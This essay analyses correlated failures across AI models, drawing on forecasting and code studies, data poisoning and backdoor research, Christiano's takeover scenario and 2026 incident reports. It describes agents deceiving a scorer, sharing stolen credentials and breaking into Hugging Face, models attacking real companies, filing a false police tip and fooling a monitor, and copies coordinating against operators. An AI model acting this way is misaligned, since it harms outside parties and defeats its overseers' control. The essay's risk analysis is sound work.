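Forecasting tests models on questions whose answers were unknown when people asked them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three now-old models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The result barely changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

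Part of that correlation comes from luck. Two forecasters who both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads will always have the same error, even though neither has made a mistake. Spiro cites earlier research that puts the correlation among human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, but a fair comparison would require people and models to answer the same questions.

In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested which newer models work best together. They had five models forecast 113 events and tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among them. The best team took two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model by itself, but removing it lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50%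 earns 0 and perfect forecasts earn 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. These differences are small for 113 questions, and Aitchison and colleagues used the same questions to choose the best team and to score it. But the pattern agrees with other research. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that repeats what the group already predicts.

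Shared errors can also affect a whole market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each order that responded to a gap between price and true value. The remaining parts were more alike among models with higher general ability. Models from the same company were not clearly more alike, but seven models are too few to rule out such an effect. Averaging over any number of these models would remove only about half of the variation in the remaining part of their orders.

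In simulated markets, prices stayed closer to the true value as more copies of a single model traded, provided the copies had accurate information. Ross and colleagues then gave every trader commentary saying that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The shared commentary caused this increase, so using different models would have helped only if some of them had not relied on it.

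### Which differences matter

If companies want models that fail on different cases, they need to know what to vary. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had 12 models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. They then simulated votes among groups of programs and calculated how much of the improvement expected from independent failures each vote achieved. For groups of five, the results were:

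| What varied | Share of the improvement when all five were the same | Share when they differed |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instruction | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model helped most, while changing the instructions hardly helped, even when the new instructions were to find an unconventional solution. *Model Capability Dominates* also reports that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not solve the problem of shared errors in mathematics. This matters because many organisations build a "second reviewer" by giving the same model new instructions.

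Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. A company that tests its models mostly on routine cases may therefore overestimate how well they will back each other up in unusual conditions.

Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, which seems to contradict the findings of Kim and colleagues and of Ross and colleagues, but the studies measured different things. On the leaderboards, Kim and colleagues looked at whether two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Nogueira and colleagues looked at whether two programs failed the same tests. Strong models might seldom fail together but still choose the same wrong answer when they do. The relationship may also differ between programming and other work, so a company can't assume that better models will be either more or less alike on its own tasks.

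Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a way to predict shared failures from models' ordinary writing. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests and compressed the answers in pairs, similar to making a zip file. Compressing two texts together saves more space when they share many patterns. Tieman and Markou adjusted the measure for how often each character appeared, so that it reflected how the models arranged their text.

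They then compared these results with the models' errors on ten unrelated tests. Shared failure beyond chance was 48% lower among the pairs of models that wrote most differently than among those that wrote most alike. Differences in the meaning of the answers alone barely predicted shared failure. After adjusting for ability and meaning, the link between writing patterns and shared failure was weak but had the same direction on all ten tests. Comparing writing patterns could help a customer choose between models whose makers disclose little, although even the most different pairs shared more failures than expected by chance.

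### How models come to share a flaw

Spiro lists three likely reasons why different models make similar errors: companies train them on much of the same public text, use similar human ratings to shape their answers, and build them in similar ways. Nobody has yet worked out how much each reason contributes.

Models may also have learned some of their shared errors from human writing. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters on Metaculus were already too confident or too doubtful about roughly the same topics as the models, though this comparison covers only five topics. If so, a person who checks a model's answers may share some of its errors. Spiro found no clear sign that forecasters had begun to copy the models, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

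Shared text can also carry a deliberate flaw. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers added malicious documents to models' training data. About 250 documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Such an attack can create a backdoor, a latent defect that the attacker planted.

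If the required number stays constant, larger training sets offer less protection than people had assumed. Several companies could also collect the same documents from the public internet and end up with the same backdoor. The experiments did not test this, and they used models much smaller than today's leading ones. Companies also filter their data and train their models further, which might remove the backdoor.

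Companies also train new models on the output of existing ones, and a new model can learn the wrong answers in that output. It can also pick up traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it produce only sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers began to prefer owls too. The version published in Nature in 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that harmful behaviour can pass from one model to another in the same way.

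Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student came from the same base model, the starting point from which developers make more specialised versions. The effect therefore can't explain why models with separate origins make the same mistakes. It is more relevant to organisations that adapt the same published model and train on one another's output, since someone inspecting the numbers would see nothing wrong.

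Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nature Asia notes that the traits in the study were simple and that the mechanism is unclear. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up the teacher's trait or a related one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. It also points out that OpenAI does not disclose how its service for further training works, which makes the results with OpenAI's models hard to interpret.

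### Is uniformity bad?

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) gave the best-known argument against algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers use the same algorithm. Their result, as summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), is that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than separate, less consistent judgements would.

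For example, two firms might hire from the same applicants, one after the other. If they share a ranking, the second firm has to take the runner-up. If it uses its own ranking, it can often hire its first choice, because the other firm wanted someone else. The shared ranking may be more accurate than either firm's own, but the second firm loses the benefit of an independent judgement.

Raghavan has since become a critic of the broader case against monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reject the common claim that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work. With 100 candidates for 90 jobs, ten people will be left without one however the firms rank them. A shared algorithm may change who those ten are, but the paper finds no general reason to expect it to exclude a whole social group more often. A shared algorithm may also make discrimination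 easier to find, because there is only one ranking to examine.

That argument works because jobs are limited, so one candidate's loss is another's gain. It doesn't apply to a wrong drug dose or a bad instruction to a power station, which benefits nobody else. If ten hospitals make the same dosing error, patients at all ten are harmed.

Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously, which is that varied algorithms together contain more information than any one of them alone and are more likely to try unfamiliar kinds of candidate. They propose combining the algorithms into one that everybody uses. The combination can do at least as well as the separate algorithms, but they are unsure whether it is practical.

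Combining models would reduce errors but make the remaining ones coincide. Suppose three banks each use a different model to check the same transactions, and each model errs independently on 10% of them. All three banks are wrong about the same transaction 0.1% of the time. If they all adopt the majority answer instead, each bank's error rate falls to 2.8%, but all three banks now make the same errors. Combining the models is worthwhile if each error does separate harm, but it may not be if the banks rely on each other to catch fraud, or if three simultaneous errors do much more damage than three scattered ones.

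Cohen and colleagues ask whether developers could avoid this problem by training several different models on one dataset. They study classifiers, which give yes-or-no answers, and the chance that all of them are wrong about the same person. Training each classifier on a separate, independent dataset would solve the problem, because if each has probability q of being wrong about that person, then t classifiers are all wrong with probability qᵗ.

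When models are trained on the same dataset, whether they make the same mistakes depends on the source of the errors. Some errors come from random choices during training. Cohen and colleagues prove that repeating the training with new random choices makes joint errors exponentially rarer if the training method is replicable. A replicable method usually produces the same classifier from different samples of data when its random choices are fixed.

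Other errors come from gaps in the data, which training more models on the same data can't fill. Suppose one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that the classifiers can learn about only from examples. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, and every classifier trained on such a sample may then misclassify its members. With 5,000 people the chance is 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, lowering the chance of a joint error to γ requires multiplying the data by a factor that grows at least in proportion to log(1/γ). The proofs don't give figures for language models, but they show that there is a limit to what a company can gain by training several models on the same text.

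### What a second model can and cannot catch

A second model from another maker is a good fallback when the first one stops working, provided the two don't share a data centre or other supplier. Correlated errors don't matter much for this purpose, because the customer needs an answer and the second model can give one about as reliably as the first.

A second model is less useful for checking answers if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers to the leaderboard questions, with each grader using its own answers as the key. The graders gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. Gradient Institute recommends adding checks of a different kind, such as human review or fixed rules. For example, a rule that no dose may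 exceed a set maximum doesn't depend on what text the models learned from.

Checking whether models disagree is often more useful than taking a vote. An organisation can copy the Swedish railways and stop, or ask a person, whenever its models differ. In the example with three models and independent errors, a person would have to review 27% of cases and would miss only the 0.1% in which all three models gave the same wrong answer. With the 5% common cause, the person would review only 14% of cases but would miss 5%. A low rate of disagreement could therefore mean that the models are accurate or that they share their mistakes.

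An organisation can find out whether two models make the same mistakes by testing them on its own work. Suppose it has 1,000 past cases with known answers, and each model gets 100 of them wrong. If the errors are independent, both models will be wrong on about 10 cases, and the second model would give a different answer in at least 90 of the cases the first got wrong. If both are wrong on 50 cases, the second model might miss half of the first one's errors. The test should include unusual cases, where Nogueira and colleagues found the most overlap, and the organisation should repeat it whenever either maker changes its model.

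## Could copies of a model act against their operators at the same time?

Models that share mistakes can spoil the work of many organisations without breaking any operator's rules. It would be more alarming if copies of one model did what their operators had forbidden, in many organisations at once. Suppose a thousand manufacturers use the same model to compare suppliers, place orders and pay invoices, with each copy following its own firm's instructions. A single copy that started diverting money would be a problem for one firm, but if all thousand did it in the same week, factories would run short of parts, suppliers would go unpaid, and few people would remember how to do the buying by hand.

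### Christiano's scenario

The best-known account of such a failure is *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He offered it as an alternative to the usual picture of one powerful AI system that takes its makers by surprise. In his version, many useful systems throughout the economy stop behaving as intended, at a point when people can no longer manage without them. He calls this a "correlated automation failure".

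Training favours whatever behaviour scores well. A model that sought influence for its own ends would have reason to score well, because people give more responsibility to systems that perform well. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such models. He worried that influence is useful for many different goals, but also thought training might instil roughly the right behaviour before a model was sophisticated enough to scheme.

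Reliance then grows because the systems work. Each purchasing firm might start with ten human buyers and keep only one after several good years. Occasionally a copy does something outrageous, and its firm deals with it. Christiano points out that a society that is good at catching small failures may never have a medium-sized one that persuades it to pay for an expensive remedy.

Then a shock occurs, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. Suppose it closes the main ports. Prices and delivery times move far outside the range covered by the model's training, and some copies begin to order ten times what their firms need. Those orders empty the warehouses. Other copies then face even stranger conditions and fail too, and frightened people make further mistakes.

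The cascade described so far could happen with models that have no aims of their own. Influence-seeking makes it worse in two ways. First, systems that had behaved well only because misbehaviour would get them shut down now have less reason to, since nobody can shut them down. Second, the firms could recover from an ordinary crash by rehiring buyers and rebuilding, but in Christiano's scenario the systems remain in place and are capable enough to resist removal.

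Christiano has since said more about why people could not go back. In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, he imagined society delegating its work to 100 billion AI "employees". People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the employees could stop anyone who tried to undo the arrangement. His later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, adds that people may no longer understand the areas in which the systems operate, because AI will also take over studying those areas and deploying systems in them.

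Replying to the 2019 essay, Wei Dai argued that AI systems could coordinate far more easily than people do, because they could adopt identical goals, becoming in effect clones. Christiano agreed that this would make the risk worse but did not think it changed the basic picture. Carl Shulman, in another reply, objected that the essay made the risk sound too mild. If armies are automated by then, he wrote, the systems that fail could include the ones that control military force. This matters to the claim that recovery would be impossible, because if the failure were limited to purchasing software at a thousand firms, those firms could still call the police.

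### What could make a thousand copies act together

Christiano's essay doesn't explain how so many systems would act within a short time. The purchasing copies could do so in three ways: through a shared disposition, a shared trigger or communication.

Suppose the purchasing model is disposed to falsify suppliers' quotes when it cannot meet a savings target honestly. All thousand copies share this disposition because they have the same weights, and each needs only an unreachable target and enough access to alter the quotes to act on it. In a normal year, firms would set unreachable targets at different times, so the fraud would be scattered. But a sharp rise in steel prices could make the targets unreachable at hundreds of firms in the same month. The resulting fraud would be a common-cause failure, not coordination, because no copy's choice would depend on what the others did or on knowing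 that they exist.

A shared trigger makes the timing more exact. The copies might behave well until 1 March, or until a particular bank fails, and then divert payments. Each copy would need a disposition to act on the trigger and some way to observe it. Every copy that can see the date would act on the same day, but only those that read the news would learn about the bank. An attacker could plant such a trigger in the training data. A provider can also accidentally change many copies' behaviour at once, as xAI did when it restored Grok's old instructions.

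The copies could also choose the moment themselves. In Christiano's scenario, the right moment is when people can no longer recover, which is much harder to recognise than a date. If each of the thousand copies picked a random day in the same year, fewer than three would act on an average day, and the firms could switch off the rest once they noticed. To act together without messages, the copies would have to make nearly the same estimate of when that moment had come, and expect one another to do so. Identical weights would help, but each copy would have a different firm's data.

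Communication requires a channel and copies that are inclined to use it. The firms could not close every channel, because a purchasing copy has to exchange messages with suppliers, some of which may use the same model for sales. The main effect of communication is to turn one copy's discovery into everyone's. Suppose each copy has one chance in 1,000 of finding a way to move money without its firm noticing. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

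1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If the copies have no contact, one firm is harmed on average. If they share what they find, one discovery could harm all thousand.

### The message board

In July 2026 many AI agents communicated in this way and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

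OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must retrieve a piece of data by exploiting one specified flaw in a program. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and OpenAI meant them to have no contact. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a system they all used to obtain software, and asked for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

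The agents soon worked out the correct answers without solving the tasks. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way, so hundreds of them joined projects to deceive it, with some assigning work to others. OpenAI was not using any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

Some agents thought Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer. On 10 July one of them found working credentials for the site exposed on the internet, and early the next morning it gained access to files on the company's servers. Other agents dropped their projects to help, and about 700 eventually took part. They reached private code and database records. At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, for reasons METR could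 not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

Contact increased participation. On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that were taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours of the first successful access. But most of the agents in the test never used the board. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 that did were at most 6% of the total.

Agents also kept communicating after they lost a channel. They had been leaving one another messages in June, and on 6 July OpenAI replaced the system they were using, which erased everything. Two days later, new agents started a message board, and about five hours after that another agent, unaware of the first board, started the one that became popular. The tendency to communicate may have come from training. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised boards during training since May, and one researcher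 told METR that the models had learned to collaborate in certain cases.

### Why the agents joined

METR's three investigators, one of them from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied the messages and the records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the reasoning that the models wrote out before acting. To check for gaps in these records, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the runs that had produced them. They concluded that the records included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

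For the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour for recruits, the investigators had an AI model list every reason that appeared in each agent's reasoning:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
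| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most of these reasons concern passing the test. The agents did seek wider access, as Christiano would expect of influence-seeking systems, but apparently to complete the task. Their altruism is harder to explain by a single agent's score, because some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others.

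The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. A third vetoed another agent's plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and that agent dropped it. Across all the records, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, and none did. If the purchasing copies behaved like this, a firm could not count on another firm's copy to alert a human.

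The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of motives, because they come largely from stored messages. The table depends on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading of what the agents wrote, and the investigators did not have time to check its classifications in detail. They found that GPT-5.6 Sol made errors and tended to adopt the agents' point of view. It also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The rest were copies of an internal model that the investigators could not test, because OpenAI had shut it down. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes that model as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

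OpenAI also set the dates the inquiry covered, agreed its seven questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong objected that an inquiry was not independent if OpenAI had these powers. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to see more data. But the inquiry did not cover whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern or what the agents would have done in other circumstances, which are the questions that matter most for copies in ordinary use.

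### Copies that never met

Anthropic's models have attacked outside systems without any contact between copies. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In one incident, four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, whose name resembled the fictional target's.

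This is good evidence that a shared disposition is enough for several copies to do the same harmful thing, but weaker evidence of copies turning against an operator. Opus 4.7 recognised the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, and the instructions did not list which systems were off limits. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

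Copies of a model with identical weights can behave differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one of the four incidents from September's assessment, a model stopped its attack when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted that model from points in the record of the incident, it usually continued the attack.

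How a copy interprets evidence also depends on what it has already seen. During its incident, Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to other copies that had not seen the earlier events, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Two purchasing copies with different histories could likewise interpret the same supplier's email differently.

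A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious behaviour on real websites, some run by American government agencies. Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, obtained data that required payment or an access code, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it identified had minimal effects.

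Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted through a police web form. It quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model claimed to have seen someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page gave no description. The police system marked the tip as spam. Detecting and reporting the episode took two months, and Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is sure that its monitoring works.

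These episodes involved different websites and several kinds of misconduct, which suggests that a willingness to overstep is not limited to one test. They also happened separately. If a thousand copies that handle purchasing each overstepped once a year, on unrelated days, they would do real damage, but the firms would have time to respond.

### From one test to a thousand firms

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had an unusual amount in common. All or nearly all were working on the same test, with the same kind of goal and the same mistaken belief about the scorer. OpenAI had launched them in large batches, and some had enough computing budget to run for days. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking. One LessWrong reader was surprised that no agents with other tasks had joined the board. The investigators got their records by searching ExploitGym runs, which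 would have missed such agents, but the check on 100 random messages suggests there were few or none.

Deployed copies differ much more. The thousand firms give their copies different budgets, suppliers and approval rules. Suppose a port closure creates an unreachable target at 60% of the firms, and 30% of firms let the copy pay suppliers without a person's approval. Suppose also that a copy in this position oversteps 21% of the time, the rate in the AISI test. If these conditions are independent, the number of firms affected is

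1,000 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.21 ≈ 38.

That would be serious for the 38 firms, but the other 962 would still have copies that obeyed their instructions. If all thousand copies had been in the same position, as in a test, 210 firms would be affected. If the copies were in contact, and 90% of those able to act joined in, as on the message board, the number would rise from 38 to 162. The agents on the board also shared credentials that none of them was supposed to have, so a firm's approval rules might not hold, and the number could be higher still. These rates come from different models doing different work, so they only illustrate how much similarity and contact can matter.

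Joint action is also easier in the example of the thousand firms because their copies all do the same job. A port closure would not trigger a copy of the same model that takes notes in a hospital. For both copies to act, the disposition would have to be very general, or the trigger would have to be something that every copy sees, such as a date or a change to the provider's standing instructions.

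Someone who shares Christiano's worry can reply that none of these differences removes a disposition in the weights. The four runs of Opus 4.7 needed no contact with each other, and OpenAI's agents started a new board after losing the old one. The reply is strongest when combined with the shock Christiano describes, because the agents that looked for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks, and a shock can make many firms' tasks impossible in the same week. A thousand copies would then be under the same pressure, even though their instructions would still differ.

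It is unclear whether the disposition would carry over to purchasing. Anthropic tested several models in recreations of its own and other companies' incidents, including one modelled on part of the Hugging Face attack. Mythos 5 was the most willing to attack outsiders or leave its sandbox. In one recreation it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5's consistency across the recreations suggests a disposition that extends beyond a single test, but all of them involved hacking, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

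Some evidence comes from settings other than hacking. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. In case studies that Anthropic published in 2026, some models altered records or hid a change to computer code, and some acted against a user's instructions for ends such as protecting another model. These examples make it more plausible that a copy handling purchases would misbehave, but they don't show how many copies would do so in the same week.

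Monitoring could contain the damage if the monitors don't share a weakness. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in the three incidents it had studied in depth. But another set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation. If all thousand firms used the same monitor, a claim like that could get past it at every firm.

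A provider could measure much of this before a crisis. It could run copies with the instructions, tools and permissions of several hundred real customers, put them all through the same simulated shock, and count how many overstepped their authority. Repeating the test with copies that can message each other would show how much communication raises that number. However, the copies might recognise the test. Anthropic is cautious about its own recreations for a related reason. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

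## Does the inference from outages to AI hold?

Writers who treat blackouts and bad updates as warnings about AI rarely spell out every step of the argument. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Organisations in many sectors use one AI model, or a few similar ones.
2. A fault or disposition in the model appears in all its copies under the same conditions.
3. It takes effect before anyone can stop it.
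4. The organisations have no working fallback.
5. The harm is therefore wide and simultaneous.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are completely true, but in practice each is true only to some degree. Suppose 30% of 10,000 organisations use a certain model, 40% of those meet the conditions that trigger its fault, the fault reaches half of those before the provider corrects it, and half of those have no fallback. The number harmed is

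10,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 300.

Halving any one of the fractions would halve the number of people harmed. But a war or natural disaster could raise several of them at once. If it doubled every fraction except the share of organisations using the model, the number harmed would be 2,400.

### Wide use and real dependence

The CrowdStrike update is the best support for the first premise, since it disrupted hospitals and airlines on the same day.

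AI suppliers in British finance may be reaching a similar position. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provide about half of the AI systems that matter most to firms. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that three suppliers account for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. In the 2024 edition of the survey, the top three made up 73% of reported cloud providers but only 44% of model providers, so firms with different models could easily share a cloud company.

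The European Central Bank (ECB) published Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026) in November. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the paper's finding that the same technology can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. CrowdStrike's customers all used Falcon for the same purpose, but a bank that screens loans with an AI model and a fund manager that summarises company reports with the same model might not realise they have anything in common.

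However, wide use of AI does not prove dependence on it. Accounts of the overlapping AI outages on 3 September 2026 describe users' complaints, not cancelled flights. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of firms in the British survey used AI agents to support decisions that people controlled, but only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. Agents could act within set limits at 46% of firms. According to Phoenix, fewer than a tenth of firms expected agents to execute trades within a year, and JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades. The first premise is already largely true if it means that financial firms use AI, but much less so if it means that AI controls their decisions.

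### Same weights, different answers

The CrowdStrike update, which crashed different machines at the same instruction, also supports the second premise. The alarm software in Ohio counts against it, because more than 100 utilities ran that program but its maker knew of only one where the defect had caused a failure.

A software bug repeats exactly, while copies of a language model can give different answers to the same request. Many copies can still fail at once, because this variation mostly affects which copies err rather than how many. If 1,000 copies in the same situation each have an independent 20% chance of making a harmful mistake, about 200 will make it. The chance that fewer than 150 will is less than one in 10,000. This failure is milder than a bug that stops all 1,000, but it may be harder to diagnose because about 800 customers will have seen nothing wrong.

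Asking a model again helps if its mistake came from chance. Three independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of error, would all be wrong 0.8% of the time. But in the study of small models' numerical estimates, a second attempt by the same model would usually have made much the same mistake.

A better objection is that copies of a model seldom meet the same conditions. The CrowdStrike fault needed only the bad file and routine activity on the machine. A model's flaw might appear only with long documents that contain tables, so some customers would meet it daily and others never. Customers also give the model different instructions. In July 2025, old instructions changed Grok's replies on X without affecting other services that used the same model. The second premise is therefore strongest for triggers that reach every customer, and weaker for flaws that depend on each customer's work.

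### How quickly anyone can react

Failures differ in how much time they leave for a response. In 2025, Spain's grid separated from France's 24 seconds after the first large disconnection. FirstEnergy's operators had an hour to act in 2003, and CrowdStrike's file did its damage in 78 minutes. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within five days. A provider can change a hosted model for everyone at once, which spreads a bad update quickly but also speeds up its repair.

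Bassill, whose company sells an AI security product, argued after the CrowdStrike outage that a bad update to a central AI model would be worse. An update can change how a security model classifies events while the model appears to be working normally. Engineers may need days to work out why the classifications changed, and may never fully explain the change. Customers of a hosted model also usually cannot go back to the previous version.

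Anthropic's models gave degraded answers for a month in 2025, which supports his concern about slow diagnosis. His point about versions is weaker now because some providers let customers stay on a fixed version for a time.

Bassill proposes running the new model beside the old one on live work and recording the new model's verdicts without acting on them. If the two disagree on 2% of 10,000 daily cases, staff have 200 cases a day to examine before they switch. Unlike an ordinary staged release, this test doesn't expose any customers to a bad change. It needs extra computing, though, and misses mistakes that both models make.

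His company's system also keeps several hours of recent data. After a problem, staff can run that data through an older model to find which verdicts would have differed. An organisation would need a much longer record to repair the damage from a month of bad answers.

### A second model when everyone needs one

The fourth premise held for the road tunnel between Detroit and Windsor, which lost all four of its power feeds in 2003. The premise did not hold for the George Washington Bridge, because one of its power sources was outside the blackout. Many financial firms use models from several companies, so they might seem to be in the same position as the bridge.

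Switching to a second model helps more with outages than with wrong answers. Even in an outage, it may fail if both models run in the same data centre, as Claude and Grok probably did in Memphis.

There may also be too little computing capacity for everyone to switch providers at once. Suppose four providers handle 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all requests. If the largest stops and all its customers move to the other three, those three have to handle two thirds more traffic than usual. A fallback that worked when one firm tested it could then fail, much as Detroit's suppliers ran out of generators when the whole region lost power.

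Many firms can't easily check for shared parts. In the British survey, only 24% said they understood their outside suppliers' systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, according to Phoenix. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and because they assessed themselves, the true level of understanding may be lower.

People are the other fallback. Most financial firms keep people in charge of important decisions, so they probably still have staff who could manage without a model. That protection will weaken if the staff stop practising the work, and counting suppliers would not reveal the change.

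### When the failed part resists repair

Blackouts and outages from bad updates end within hours or days partly because the part that caused them does not resist repair. The trees that touched FirstEnergy's lines could not act to stay in contact with them, and CrowdStrike's faulty file could not hide from the technicians who deleted it. An AI system acting against its operator might keep causing the failure and hide from the people trying to stop it. Past outages would then be a poor guide to how long the failure would last, and reserves that have outlasted every blackout so far could run out.

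A provider could still shut down the servers that run a hosted model. Its customers would then face an ordinary outage, and past outages are good evidence of how that would disrupt their work. A provider may hesitate to stop a misbehaving model if hospitals cannot work without it, so fallbacks make it easier to shut the model down.

The off switch helps only if someone notices that the model is acting against its operators, and a model can hide this. The provider also can't shut down copies of a published model that run on other people's machines. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents tried to deceive a scorer and built a new message board after losing an old channel. Hugging Face still shut the last of them out within three days of the first successful access. But those agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and agents trying to stay active might be much harder to remove.

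Cyberattacks by people are a better comparison here than outages, because intruders hide, react to repairs and come back. How long organisations take to expel them would be more useful evidence than the length of blackouts.

### What outages can make more likely

Everything so far concerns how much harm would follow if a widely used model failed or turned against its operators. Outages are good evidence about exposure and how harm spreads, but they are almost no evidence about how likely a model is to turn against its operators.

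Bayes' rule shows why. Let H be the claim that a widely used model is disposed to act against its operators in conditions it will meet in ordinary use, and let E be the record of outages. P(H) is the probability of H before considering E, and P(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. The probability of H after considering E is

P(H | E) = P(E | H)P(H) / [P(E | H)P(H) + P(E | not H)P(not H)].

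Suppose P(H) starts at 5%. Overgrown trees and a missing 21st value cause outages whatever any AI model is disposed to do, and the 2003 blackout happened long before companies used such models. If the record of outages had a 90% probability either way, then

P(H | E) = (0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.05.

The 0.9 cancels, so the probability stays at 5%.

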